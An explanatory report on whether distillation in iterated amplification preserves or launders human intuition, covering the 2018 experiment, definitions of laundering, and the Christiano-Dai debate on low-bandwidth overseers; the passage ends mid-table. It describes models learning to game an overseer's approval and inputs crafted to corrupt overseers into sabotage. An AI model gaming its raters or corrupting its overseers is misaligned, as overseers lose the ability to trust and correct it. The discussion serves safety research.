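# Does distillation in iterated amplification preserve human intuition or launder it?

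## How does iterated amplification work, and where does intuition enter it?

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that are too hard for a person to do, or even to judge. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano devised it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described the method and tried it on five small problems in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*.

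Iterated amplification is meant for tasks that lack a practical training signal, which is a measure of how well the model is doing. A program can supply that signal for a game of Go by working out who won, and a person can supply it for labelling photographs. Neither can supply it directly for a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. Developers could wait to see how each design performs, but every new data point would take ten years. They could instead train on something quick to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a model strongly optimized for that number may manipulate users into giving high ratings. Christiano and colleagues propose building the signal from smaller judgments that a person can make.

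Many of those smaller judgments will be intuitive. People can often tell that an argument is weak or a price is too high without being able to say how they reached that judgment, an ability called tacit knowledge. Whether iterated amplification is safe depends partly on what training does with these intuitions, since it might preserve a skill that nobody could have written down but might also build an unchecked guess into every later model.

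### The loop

The method uses a human expert, H, and a model, X. H is the overseer, the person whose answers supply the training signal. To answer a question Q, H picks a smaller question that would help, X answers it, and H reads the answer and picks another. After a fixed number of these exchanges, H writes her own answer to Q. Breaking Q up like this is called decomposition, and the whole step is called amplification. Amplify(H, X) denotes the team that does it, one human with several copies of the model.

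In the next step, distillation, the developers train X to produce the team's answer directly from Q, so that one quick call to the model replaces the slow consultation. H then works with the improved X on harder questions. Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, writes the procedure as a single repeated line of pseudocode, which is X ← Distill(Amplify(H, X)) with X for the model.

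At the start, X answers at random and H ignores it. H answers the questions she can handle alone, and X learns to copy those answers. She can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into parts that X now gets right. Christiano and colleagues argue that each round needs only a small improvement. If ten copies of X working together do ten per cent better than one copy alone, X can still learn from the team's answers.

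The nearest precedent is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind built in 2017. Its network proposed moves from the current board position. A search procedure called the network thousands of times to look ahead and find better moves, and the developers then trained the network to predict the search's choices. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the finished program's Elo rating as 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The lower rating is roughly that of a human professional, and the network reached it without explicit look-ahead, so distillation can produce something very like good intuition. But every training game had a winner, and the network's estimates of who was ahead were trained to match that result. Iterated amplification has no such outside result. Its standard for a good answer is implicit in how H chooses her subquestions and combines the replies.

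### One clause, two rounds

Suppose a small bakery leases an oven. One clause of the lease lets the supplier raise the monthly charge by any amount on thirty days' notice, and requires the bakery to pay six months' charges if it ends the lease early. Is the clause fair? H is a contracts lawyer, and X has so far learned to copy her only on small questions.

In the first round the lawyer asks X what the supplier can do under the clause, what leaving would cost, whether such terms are common in equipment leases, and whether a firm of this size could bear the exit fee. X replies that the supplier can set any price, that leaving costs six months' charges, that both terms are common, and that the fee would be heavy but bearable. Neither term alone bothers her much, but together they let the supplier raise the price on a customer who can hardly afford to leave, and she answers "unfair". After she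 has judged a few thousand clauses this way, the developers train X to give her verdict from the clause alone.

In the second round, she faces the bigger question of whether the bakery should sign the whole forty-page lease. "Is the clause fair?" is now one of thirty subquestions, and X immediately returns "unfair" with no mention of exit fees. She weighs this verdict against a generous repair warranty and decides that the bakery should sign. The developers then train the next X on her decision.

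"Heavy but bearable" was a guess in the first round. By the second, it is part of a verdict that is itself part of another verdict, and nothing the lawyer sees shows that the guess was ever made. This follows from the design. Christiano and colleagues say that the decomposition is "discarded as an artifact of training" and that the model's final procedure will generally not mirror it.

### The ideal behind the loop, and two ways to distil

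If every distillation were perfect and the rounds never stopped, the result would be what Christiano calls HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a human answers a question with the help of a machine, and the machine answers exactly as that human would if she had the machine to consult. This amounts to an endless tree of copies of one person, each passing smaller questions down and answers up. A commenter on Cotra's post calculates that if each human consults two copies of the previous model, and the first model is useless, then after n rounds the model is imitating a group of 2ⁿ − 1 humans.

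Real training only approximates this tree. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that the loop reaches HCH only with unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time. Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, adds that no model in the process ever thinks like HCH. The resemblance appears only during amplification, when copies of the model divide up the work. So even if a tree of sensible humans is reassuring, that reassurance does not automatically extend to the network that developers train to match the tree's answers.

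If hard problems need flashes of insight that HCH's trees of humans cannot reproduce, Hubinger expects amplification by imitation to fall short of what other AI systems can do. Much depends on whether intuitive skill still works when it is broken into pieces.

Developers can distil by training X to imitate Amplify(H, X), which means shrinking the difference between their answers. They can also train X on reward. X then proposes answers, the overseer rates them with help from copies of the model, and training pushes X towards the answers rated highest. Hubinger calls this second method approval-based amplification. Its limit is generally a tree in which models alternate with humans, rather than HCH. The newest model is at the top, and each model is trained to win the approval of the human just below it, who judges with the help of an older model further down. He thinks it would be hard to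 guarantee anything about such a tree because the models may learn to game the approval.

The two methods use intuition quite differently. Imitation trains the model to copy the lawyer's judgment that something is "unfair", whether or not that judgment is good. With reward, her sense of fairness is used to score answers, and training searches for answers that score well. This can be an advantage, since people often recognise a good idea that they could not have produced. But she developed her sense of fairness on ordinary leases and ordinary arguments, and now she has to judge arguments that training selected because she liked them. Hubinger worries about ideas that sound convincing but have faults that take a long time to show.

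Christiano's own plan combines imitation and reward. In Zhu's account, imitation mainly gets the new model started, and most of the assurance comes from reward, with the overseer also questioning the model about why it acted as it did. The plan therefore depends heavily on informed oversight, meaning oversight by someone who knows enough about how an answer was produced to reward it correctly.

### Where intuition gets in

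Intuition first enters in the choice of subquestions. The lawyer asked about price and exit but not whether the bakery's owner had time to read the lease, and no rule told her to leave that out. A choice like this can determine the result before anyone answers the subquestions. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a case in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subquestions drew out what a conversation was about, but the question of whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously was lost.

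Intuition also enters at the smallest questions, which someone answers directly instead of splitting further. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of deciding whether one line in a computer's log file is suspicious, a task small enough for a person to do directly but one that still requires trained judgment. In the transit example that Christiano and colleagues work through, the overseer must evaluate "our intrinsic time preferences", meaning how much people care about the near future compared with the distant one. This question sits three levels below the main one, under the comparison of costs, and there is no record to check the answer against.

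Someone also has to weigh the answers. Costs, risks and benefits are in different units, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that combining them takes value judgments, such as which risks to accept. They want X to learn these judgments along with everything else, and they expect it to eventually help with the weighing. In the bakery's case, the verdict came entirely from this step, since none of the answers alone suggested "unfair".

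When developers distil using rewards, intuition can also enter through the overseer's ratings. A lawyer who prefers the second of two draft opinions may be responding to its reasoning or to its tone, and her rating will look the same either way.

The last opening belongs to the model. X trains on verdicts, and it will use any pattern in the clauses that predicts them, including patterns the lawyer never noticed and would reject if she saw them. Some reliance on such patterns may be unavoidable. Asked how anyone would decompose translation between languages, where people have little explicit knowledge of what they do, Christiano answered (in Zhu's paraphrase) that at some point one probably has to fall back on "some brute statistical regularity" that X commonly leads to Y, with no further breakdown. (X and Y here are just any two things that go together.)

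These openings for intuition affect one another. By the second round, the smallest answers that reach the lawyer come from the model's own patterns, which it learned from how she weighed earlier ones.

### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five computational puzzles. In each one the model received a set of facts and had to answer questions about it:

- apply a permutation (a fixed shuffling of 64 items) to an item up to 64 times over;
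- work out the value of a variable at the end of a chain of 64 assignments;
- add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern with wildcards;
- find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links;
- find which tree in a forest a given point belongs to.

The permutation task shows the mechanics. Let σ be the shuffle, and suppose the question is where item x lands after 13 applications, σ¹³(x). The splitting rule gives σ¹³(x) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(x))). H asks X for σ⁶(x) and receives some item y, asks X for σ⁶(y) and receives z, then looks up σ(z) in the facts. If X has already learned to handle six applications, the answer is right, and training on many such answers teaches X to handle thirteen in one step. The process can start because H can answer questions about two or three applications without X, by looking up every step.

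For H, the researchers used a short program written for each task, rather than a person, to choose the subquestions and combine the replies. To limit calls to H, as would be necessary with a real expert, they also trained a second model, H′, to predict what H would do. Four processes ran in parallel. The first recorded H working with X, the second trained H′ on those records, the third used H′ in place of H to produce large numbers of questions with answers, and the fourth trained X on them. X therefore learned from H's decisions only through H′'s imitation of them.

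X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the true answers, at about twice the computation per question. The ordinary method needed tens of millions of correct examples, while iterated amplification needed between 6,000 calls to H (for the chain of assignments) and 24,000 (for distances in the network). It needed so few because H′ only has to learn how to split a problem and combine the pieces, which is far easier than learning to solve it. That is a little worrying if we care about preserving intuition, because so few decisions by H shaped everything that X trained on. If H had been a real lawyer, any quirk in those decisions would have spread just as widely.

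On the permutation task, accuracy fell slightly at each stage. X was always somewhat less accurate than the team it imitated, and the team at each depth of splitting was slightly less accurate than X had been at the depth below, because the team needed several right answers in a row.

None of this bears on human intuition, and the reason is plain once the experiment is set beside the bakery's lease.

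| Where judgment enters | The bakery's lease | The 2018 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of subquestions | The lawyer's sense of what matters | A rule the researchers wrote |
| Smallest answers | "Heavy but bearable" | Looked up in the facts, correct by construction |
| Weighing | Two common terms make a trap | A fixed calculation |
| Final rating | Her preference between drafts, if training uses reward | None, since X learned by imitation |
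| The model's own regularities | Whatever in a clause's wording predicts "unfair" | Unknown shortcuts, tested against true answers |

OpenAI acknowledged that these tasks have direct solutions "which we pretend we don't know". Wherever a person would have used judgment, the researchers used a procedure they knew to be right. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments give no evidence about whether humans can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions humans would produce.

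The last row of the table is the exception. Nobody specified how X should solve the tasks, and the paper says it may "learn heuristics that treat the problem holistically". The experiment shows that a network can learn from a slow process to get the right answers quickly, which is evidence that distillation can work when its inputs are sound. The researchers could tell that it had worked because they had correct answers to check against, but there are none for the lease.

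### Training in 2025 and 2026

The full scheme, in which a person directs copies of a model through subquestions, is still mostly a proposal. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) lists it with debate and similar ideas as a possible way to train models on "fuzzy" tasks, which are hard to supervise. Humans would check the easy subtasks and use those judgments to assess the main task. But parts of the loop are now common practice.

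In iterated amplification, the student learns from a slower system in which a human directs the student itself. "Distillation" now usually means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* explains, or, in a stricter technical sense, training it to match the stronger model's full probability distribution.

Models now learn from the results of their own search. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers, which amplifies what it could say immediately, and developers can train the model on the outcome. The company Deep Cogito says it does this and calls it IDA. Its *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) describes feeding the reasoning back into the model's parameters to give it a better "intuition" for which line of thought to follow, and reports reasoning chains 60 per cent shorter than those of the rival model DeepSeek R1. *Prompting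 Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model that writes prompts for other models. The prompt-writing model trains on its past successes until it can produce in one attempt what used to take several rounds of critique and correction.

Neither account gives anyone H's role of picking the subquestions and weighing the replies, so any goal the process has must come from somewhere else. In mathematics and programming, it comes from an external check on the proof or program. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* gives such unambiguous rewards as a reason why this kind of training works in those fields. This is much closer to AlphaGo Zero than to Christiano's proposal. An intuition that a model forms this way has at least been tested, though only on problems whose answers can be checked.

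Outside those fields, the signal is again a judgment, often made by a machine. Ord imagines developers generating many essays, editing them over several rounds, and keeping those that score best for originality and insight, but he leaves open who does the scoring. Many developers already train on ratings from another model, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) warns that such machine labels can be brittle or exploitable. The rating model itself learned from earlier data, some of it human, so this process resembles approval-based amplification, except that the human judgment enters at least one round earlier.

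Users can end up acting as overseers without knowing it. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) studied a series of models, each trained on selected outputs of earlier ones. Planning improved markedly when the selection kept only valid plans. But once a model is in general use, the selection may consist of what users choose to keep or discard. The paper describes this as a serious safety risk, because the next model then trains on an implicit reward that is difficult to control. A user who discards a draft because it felt wrong makes the same kind of judgment as the lawyer, and leaves even less of a record.

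## What would count as preserving an intuition, and what as laundering it?

"Preserving" and "laundering" both need definitions before any evidence can bear on the question, and so does "intuition".

### Skills that people cannot put into words

The standard account of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts with skills such as cycling. A cyclist can keep her balance with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how she does it. Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two ways of knowing. We know a thing focally when we attend to it, and subsidiarily when we rely on it while attending to something else. Someone who recognises a friend attends to the friend and relies on details of the face, most of which she could not list. Attending to the details tends to spoil the performance. A batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball,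 and a person who says "table" twenty times while listening to the sound finds that the word loses its meaning.

Polanyi thinks medical diagnosis works in the same way. Textbooks list the symptoms, but students have to learn to apply the lists at the bedside. The teacher can only show them cases, and they have to discover for themselves what connects the cases. Distillation also leaves the connection between examples unstated. A human trainee would probably settle on roughly what the lawyer had in mind, because the two have so much else in common, whereas X may learn something different that fits the same verdicts.

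Psychologists usually define intuition by how it feels to have one. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, describes intuitive responses as coming with little apparent effort and typically without conscious awareness. He cites the psychologist Kenneth Hammond, who contrasts intuition with analysis, where a person can set out and defend each step. Neither is automatically more accurate. Hammond argues that a misplaced decimal point can make a calculation badly wrong, whereas an intuition is rarely exactly right but also rarely far off, as long as it has no systematic bias. That condition matters here because training would copy a systematic bias along with everything else.

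*Intuition*, an essay on whether human thinking can be divided into parts, proposes testing instead whether the person can explain the answer afterwards. A mathematician may feel that a conjecture is true and find a short proof two minutes later. From then on she will cite the proof and stop calling her belief an intuition, even though the proof was not what convinced her. This test suits this report's question better because an overseer also sees a judgment after someone has made it and has to ask what supports it.

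### Unexplained, unverified, unverifiable

A judgment is unexplained if nobody can give the steps behind it. It is unverified if nobody has checked it, either step by step or against outcomes, and unverifiable if nobody could check it in the time available. An unexplained judgment can still have support, though it is easy to confuse being unexplained with being unverified or unverifiable.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care are a good counterexample. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes research on nurses who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they knew, but the blood tests could verify their judgment. Researchers then questioned them closely about particular incidents and found a range of cues, some of them missing from the medical literature and a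 few of them the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers built a course around them so that new nurses could learn the skill along with the evidence for it.

No one has verified the lawyer's "heavy but bearable", but someone could by going through the bakery's accounts or finding out what happened to similar firms that had to pay such a fee. The choice between transit designs is harder to verify, because its outcome will arrive too late to use in training. There may be no outcome against which to check the time preferences behind that choice, since no later event would show that people had cared too little about the distant future. We could ask them again after they had thought about it longer, but that would only give us another judgment of the same kind.

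### Preservation

An intuition is preserved if the trained model keeps the intuition's reliability on the questions people will use the model for. Suppose the lawyer would correctly judge 90 per cent of the clauses X will be used on, and X's verdicts match hers on 95 per cent of them. If every verdict is either "fair" or "unfair", X is right on between 85 per cent of the clauses, if she would have been right wherever they disagree, and 95 per cent, if she would have been wrong wherever they disagree. Either figure would be close enough to hers to count as preservation.

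The developers will find it hard to measure how often X agrees with the lawyer on the clauses it will see in use, because most of the clauses they have are like the ones it trained on. If those all came from equipment leases, 95 per cent agreement is weak evidence that X would match her judgment on franchise contracts. The lawyer might notice that a franchise contract was outside her experience, while X might judge it as quickly as usual.

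Preserving an intuition isn't necessarily good, either. If the lawyer's verdicts were no better than a coin toss, a model that did equally badly would have preserved her intuition perfectly.

### Laundering

Several recent papers on AI use the word "laundering", but apparently none defines it for iterated amplification. The nearest definition is in Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, which is about AI agents that call software tools and act on the results. In one example, an agent asks a "risk expert" tool to assess a task. The tool is only another language model, but the agent records its reply of "high risk" as it would a database reading, and treats it as an observation. Romanchuk and Bondar define semantic laundering as what happens when a weakly supported claim crosses a trusted boundary and is then treated as strongly supported, although no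 step added a new observation or a validated rule of inference.

Distillation can be this kind of boundary. But the definition is too strict for a discussion of intuition, because it treats anything a language model generates as weakly supported, however it arrives. If a model had judged ten thousand clauses and outcomes had shown it to be right about 9,800 of them, most people would rightly take its next verdict seriously.

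The definition adopted here therefore lets a track record count as a check. Iterated amplification launders an intuition when all of these are true:

- nobody has checked the judgment independently, either step by step or against outcomes;
- the judgment has lost its mark of doubt, meaning whatever would have told a later user that it was a guess;
- later steps rely on it as if someone had checked it.

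"Heavy but bearable" meets all three conditions. If an accountant had checked the bakery's books in the first round, the lawyer could safely rely on X's verdict in the second without knowing where it came from, much as people rely on multiplication tables. If X had answered "unfair, though nobody has checked whether the bakery could pay the exit fee", the answer would still rest on a guess, but she would know that. If she treated X's replies as hints and worked through each clause again herself, the missing doubt would do little harm, but she would lose most of the benefit of having X.

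The mark of doubt can include a source and a hedge, and a bare "unfair" from X has neither. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, gives the example of an AI agent that is told "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" and stores a note that Alice became an administrator on a particular date. A later step reads the note and gives her access she should not have. Nobody can go back and correct a note that lacks its source, and a note that lacks its hedge looks settled. According to *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), the missing hedge is what changes an agent's behaviour, because the agent responds to how confident the wording is and largely ignores the source.

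This can happen without anyone being dishonest. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) applies the word "laundering" to the training that shapes what models say about themselves. One group collects the text, another curates it and another rates the answers. None of them does anything wrong, yet the finished model shows no trace of their decisions. Similarly, the lawyer accepted a reasonable guess, and the developers trained X on her considered verdict.

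Philosophers have their own version, "knowledge laundering", in which a person's evidence comes back to her with a higher standing than it had when she passed it on. In *Acquittal from Knowledge Laundering*, Piñeros Glasscock (2021) discusses a case adapted from John MacFarlane. Beth tells Arnold that she hasn't moved the car they share. Arnold is only wondering whether to go shopping, so her word is enough for him to conclude that the car is in the driveway. Later Beth has to decide whether to insure the car. She phones Arnold, who tells her it is in the driveway, relying only on what she told him. MacFarlane used the case against the view that knowledge requires more evidence when more is at stake. On that view, Arnold knows where the car is and Beth can apparently learn it from him, even though her own evidence was too weak for her to know it.

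Piñeros Glasscock replies that nearly every theory of knowledge runs into cases like this, and that the mistake is to assume that testimony passes on knowledge regardless of the listener's situation. In the second round, the lawyer is in Beth's position. When she first accepted the guess about the exit fee, it affected one clause among thousands. Now it comes back to her as part of X's verdict, and the whole lease depends on it, so the guess may no longer be good enough.

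### Right or wrong, tracked or lost

None of the three conditions mentions whether the judgment is correct. Accuracy and laundering are separate matters, as these four cases illustrate.

| | Origin tracked | Origin lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | A chess master recommends a good move on instinct. Everyone knows it is her instinct, and her rating shows how far to trust it. | A translator picks the right phrase for an idiom by ear. Her agency copies it into a glossary as the approved term, and nobody checks it. |
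| **Wrong** | A stock picker recommends a bad share. His clients know it is a hunch and can look up his past results. | The same hunch goes into a pension fund's spreadsheet as "expected growth, 8 per cent", and the fund plans around it. |

Both cases on the right are laundering, because nobody checked the judgment and other people now rely on it. If a second translator had independently reviewed the glossary, the agency would have lost the origin of the phrase without laundering the judgment behind it.

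The translator's case also shows that an intuition can be preserved and laundered at once. A model trained on her work might choose phrases as well as she does, while its users don't know that the choices rest on one person's intuition. This may never harm them. But if the agency moves from novels to patents, where the usual phrase could be wrong, nobody will know which glossary entries to recheck.

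Distillation can thoroughly hide where right answers came from. In *Data Laundering* (2024), student models learned from a teacher model with knowledge of a benchmark's test answers. Although they learned from it on other, legitimate training data, the students then scored above chance on the benchmark, while small models of the same types scored at chance without this help. Inspecting only the students' training questions would not have revealed the problem.

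### When expert intuition deserves trust

If a track record can stand in for an explanation, we need to know which kinds of judgment could have a good track record. Daniel Kahneman is known for documenting errors in intuitive judgment, and Gary Klein for studying experts, such as fire commanders, whose intuitions often worked. They expected to disagree when they wrote their 2009 paper together, but they mostly agreed.

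Kahneman and Klein adopt the psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", meaning that something in the situation matches a pattern in the expert's memory. So the environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, even if the expert could not name them, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

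A burning building usually gives some sign before it collapses, and a fire commander sees many fires. Publicly available information about a share is probably already in its price, so a stock picker has very little to recognise, however long he practises. Long-range political forecasts fail for a similar reason. The specialists whom Philip Tetlock studied did no better at them than untrained newspaper readers. (In noisy fields like these, simple statistical models often beat the experts.)

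Hogarth calls an environment wicked when people learn the wrong lesson from it. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician confirmed his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and his predictions kept coming true because he infected people by not washing his hands between patients.

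An expert's confidence is little help in telling good intuitions from bad ones, because Kahneman and Klein find that correct and incorrect intuitions feel the same to the person who has them. Confidence often reflects how consistent the evidence is, so a lot of weak, repetitive evidence can make people very confident. An overseer should probably worry about this when ten copies of one model give matching answers. Expertise can also vary between tasks in the same job. Auditors who are good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and neither they nor the people observing them can easily tell where their skill ends.

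In iterated amplification, some of the smallest questions come reasonably close to meeting both conditions. Break-ins tend to leave regular traces in a log file, and an analyst who flags a suspicious line often finds out soon afterwards whether she was right, though she may never hear about the attacks she missed. The question about the exit fee meets only the first condition. There are fairly regular signs that a small firm is about to run out of money, but a contracts lawyer seldom learns what became of her clients. Developers could help by collecting the outcomes and showing them to her.

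Intuition is less reliable on the larger questions, because they lack quick, clear feedback, and iterated amplification is meant for tasks of this kind. If an overseer has to judge whether an AI system's plan would leave people better off in twenty years, her position is much closer to that of Tetlock's forecasters than to that of the nurses.

Rewards could make the environment wicked. As training moves X towards the drafts the lawyer rates highly, each new batch would look better to her even if X were only getting better at pleasing her. Her ratings help to produce this apparent improvement, as the physician's hands helped to produce the typhoid, but she could easily conclude from it that X is improving and her ratings are sound.

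Value judgments are harder to classify. If fairness is whatever the parties would accept after careful thought, the lawyer's snap verdict is evidence of what they would accept, and her reliability is how often her verdicts match it. To measure that, someone would have to do the careful thinking in at least some cases. Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to judgments that events can prove wrong, so they give little guidance on other judgments.

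### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

X carries verdicts forward without the grounds for them. People do this too, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether they are entitled to. You may be sure that a neighbour's name is Fred but not remember how you learned it. The belief still seems justified, but if evidentialism is right that justification depends on the evidence you have now, it is not obvious what justifies it. Dogramaci's *Forget and Forgive* calls this problem of forgotten evidence important and unsolved.

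Sakuragi's *Successfully remembering a belief and the problem of forgotten evidence* examines a pair of cases that Alvin Goldman used to sharpen the problem. Two people hold the same belief from memory, and both have irreversibly forgotten why. One had good evidence and the other bad. If justification depends only on their present states of mind, it is hard to see how one could be justified and the other not. An overseer who sees only X's verdict has the same difficulty, because "unfair" looks the same whether it came from careful reading or a guess.

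Distillation doesn't fit preservationism, which is a popular answer. Preservationism holds that a belief that was justified when you formed it stays justified for as long as memory keeps it, unless you acquire a reason to doubt it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* points out that this view fits poorly with modern psychology, in which memory partly rebuilds what it recalls instead of storing it unchanged. Distillation is a more extreme case because X gives verdicts on clauses the lawyer never saw. She gave no earlier verdict on those clauses whose justification X's verdicts could inherit, so they can be only as good as X's general reliability.

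People forget their doubts as well as their evidence. Suppose you saw boxes in the basement this morning, and your spouse then told you that the children had taken them outside. The philosophers Richard Feldman and Matthew McGrath think that if you forget the conversation, you can be justified in believing the boxes are still in the basement, because a reason you have forgotten no longer counts against what you believe. They may be right that the belief is reasonable, but it is still false. A bakery that signs the lease will care much more about whether it can pay the fee than about whether its adviser was reasonable.

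This defence has an exception that fits the developers' position quite well. If you remember that you once had a reason to doubt something, you arguably still have one, even if you can't recall what it was. The developers know that some of the lawyer's thousands of verdicts rested on guesses. If they no longer know which, they have to doubt all of them somewhat, including the many that were sound.

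Unlike people, though, developers using iterated amplification have some choice about what evidence is forgotten. They can keep a transcript of every consultation, even though X learns only from the final answers.

### The fuel gauge

If X's verdicts depend on its general reliability, someone has to find out how reliable it is. Using X's own answers to do this is circular, a problem the philosopher Jonathan Vogel raised in 2000 as an objection to reliabilism. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* defines reliabilism roughly as the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it and the believer has no reason to doubt it.

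In Vogel's example, Roxanne has a reliable fuel gauge but no evidence that it is reliable. On the first day it reads "full". She believes that the tank is full, notes that the gauge read "full", and concludes that the gauge was right. After doing the same every day for ten days, she has a flawless record for the gauge and infers that it is reliable. This reasoning, called bootstrapping, is clearly flawed, although the gauge does work and each step appears acceptable under reliabilism. Stewart Cohen argued that the problem affects any theory that lets a source justify beliefs before the person has reason to think the source reliable. But if we always demand that reason first, it is hard to see how anyone could come to have justified beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* concludes that no solution seems completely satisfactory.

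The flaw in Roxanne's method is easy to express in terms of probability. A check supports a claim only if it is more likely to succeed when the claim is true than when it is false. Her check compares the gauge with a belief that she took from the gauge, so it always succeeds:

P(match | gauge reliable) = P(match | gauge broken) = 1

Ten matches, or ten thousand, therefore tell her nothing.

The developers would be doing something similar if they tested X against the lawyer's verdicts and called the result accuracy. X could fail that test, so the result is evidence of how well X copied her. But a perfect copy of a bad judge would pass, so passing is no evidence that her verdicts were right.

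They could also ask the lawyer to work through a clause again with help from X, and compare this slower answer with X's immediate one. This is better than Roxanne's method, because the slow answer might disagree. How much better depends on how often the slow answer repeats X's mistakes. Suppose X is right about 80 per cent of clauses, and the slow answer agrees with 95 per cent of X's correct answers. If the slow answer also repeats 90 per cent of X's mistakes, agreement raises the chance that X is right from 80 to only about 81 per cent, compared with 95 per cent if it repeats 20 per cent of them. The slow answer would probably repeat the "heavy but bearable" mistake, because the lawyer would ask X about the exit fee again and get much the same reply.

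Roxanne could settle the matter with a dipstick. For a lease, the nearest equivalents are court rulings and the later accounts of firms that signed similar terms, and developers could check at least a sample of X's verdicts against them. It is much less clear what could be used to check a judgment about how much the distant future matters.

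## Does human intuition survive when tasks are broken into small pieces?

The bakery's lawyer read the whole clause before she called it unfair. In the version of iterated amplification that Christiano thought most likely to be safe, she would see only a few words at a time and pass the rest on unread, so she might never notice that two ordinary terms were unfair in combination. In 2018, Christiano and Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, argued about the drawbacks of this restriction in the comments on Dai's post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*.

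### A translator who never sees the sentence

Dai's example was translation. A bilingual person has learned from years of examples which English sentence fits a French one, but she can't write that knowledge down and can use it only by translating. The French word *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and she knows which is meant as soon as she sees whether the sentence is about a courtroom or a salad. If she sees the word alone, she can only list both meanings.

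Christiano accepted this and proposed to break the task up anyway. Nobody in the process would look at a whole sentence, and the translations would get worse. After enough rounds, the system might know no French and be able to suggest only that the user find a dictionary. He called the person in this arrangement an "impoverished overseer", someone who can respond only to the billion or so most common queries.

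Christiano hoped the system could regain the skill from outside sources. A system that reasons well enough could learn French from dictionaries, translated books and human translators, and could store what it learned in as rich a form as any other trained model. Using outside sources has risks too, but Christiano thought this approach would at least separate those risks from the problem of training the model.

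Dai replied that much more than French was at stake, because the overseer is also supposed to keep the system corrigible. Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* uses the word broadly, for an AI system that helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. When Dai tried to describe how he would do this himself, he found that he would form a picture of the user, use it to interpret the request, and then balance the request against the user's values. Most of that depends on tacit knowledge. An overseer who saw only fragments would take requests too literally, and she might not realise it, because people who know a language poorly often can't tell that a sentence is ambiguous.

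### Why the pieces have to be small

Christiano was willing to lose so much skill because a large input might contain what he calls an attack, a message that would lead its reader to sabotage the project. Several copies of a person working together can guard against random failures. If she behaves destructively on one random day in a million, two copies are very unlikely to do so on the same day. But an attack that works on one copy would work on every copy who reads it. Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, gives misleading philosophy and blackmail as possible examples, and points out that the first copy to be corrupted can spread the attack to the others. Large teams are especially exposed because they involve more consultations. If each consultation independently has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the overseer, a tree of a million consultations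 has about a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one corrupted overseer.

Christiano's remedy was to make sure that no individual ever sees anything complex enough to be an attack. He measured complexity by rarity. Let μ(Q) be the probability that someone who picked queries at random, by some well-meaning method, would come up with the query Q. Its complexity is then

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

A stock question such as "when did this happen?" has low complexity, and a specific ten-page argument has very high complexity. Half the time, the imagined method picks a random question and then picks one of the N subquestions that come up in answering it. So if a subquestion Q′ could have come from many different questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, it must be fairly common:

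μ(Q′) ≥ (1/2N) Σ μ(Qᵢ)

Asking when an event happened could be part of asking whether it caused the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. With sixteen subquestions per question, 2N is 32, or 2⁵, so each subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about the question it came from. This is a problem for intuition, because the same loss of information that makes the pieces safe deprives the translator of her context. (Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition of complexity and offered it as a starting point.)

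To decide how small the pieces should be, he estimated how many queries people could search for attacks. One person trying a query every thirty seconds, forty hours a week, gets through about 200,000 a year, and ten people get through two million. He suspected that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would. It therefore seemed practical to test whether 10⁸ random queries contained an attack, and he felt fairly safe relying on that many. He felt unsafe at 10³⁰, and wasn't sure where between the two attacks would appear. These numbers are guesses, but even with the thousandfold gain, ten people would need about 5 × 10²⁰ years to cover 10³⁰ queries.

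Saunders worked out what an overseer could see if she were limited to 10⁸ or 10³⁰ possible inputs. With 10⁸, she could see six pixels of a coarse greyscale image, five arbitrary letters, or about ten words of ordinary English, which takes little information to encode because it is so predictable. With 10³⁰, she could see 24 pixels, twenty letters or 38 words. He calls an overseer with either limit a low-bandwidth overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer gets the whole task and has between fifteen minutes and a day to look at as much of it as she can.

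| | Low-bandwidth overseer | High-bandwidth overseer |
|---|---|---|
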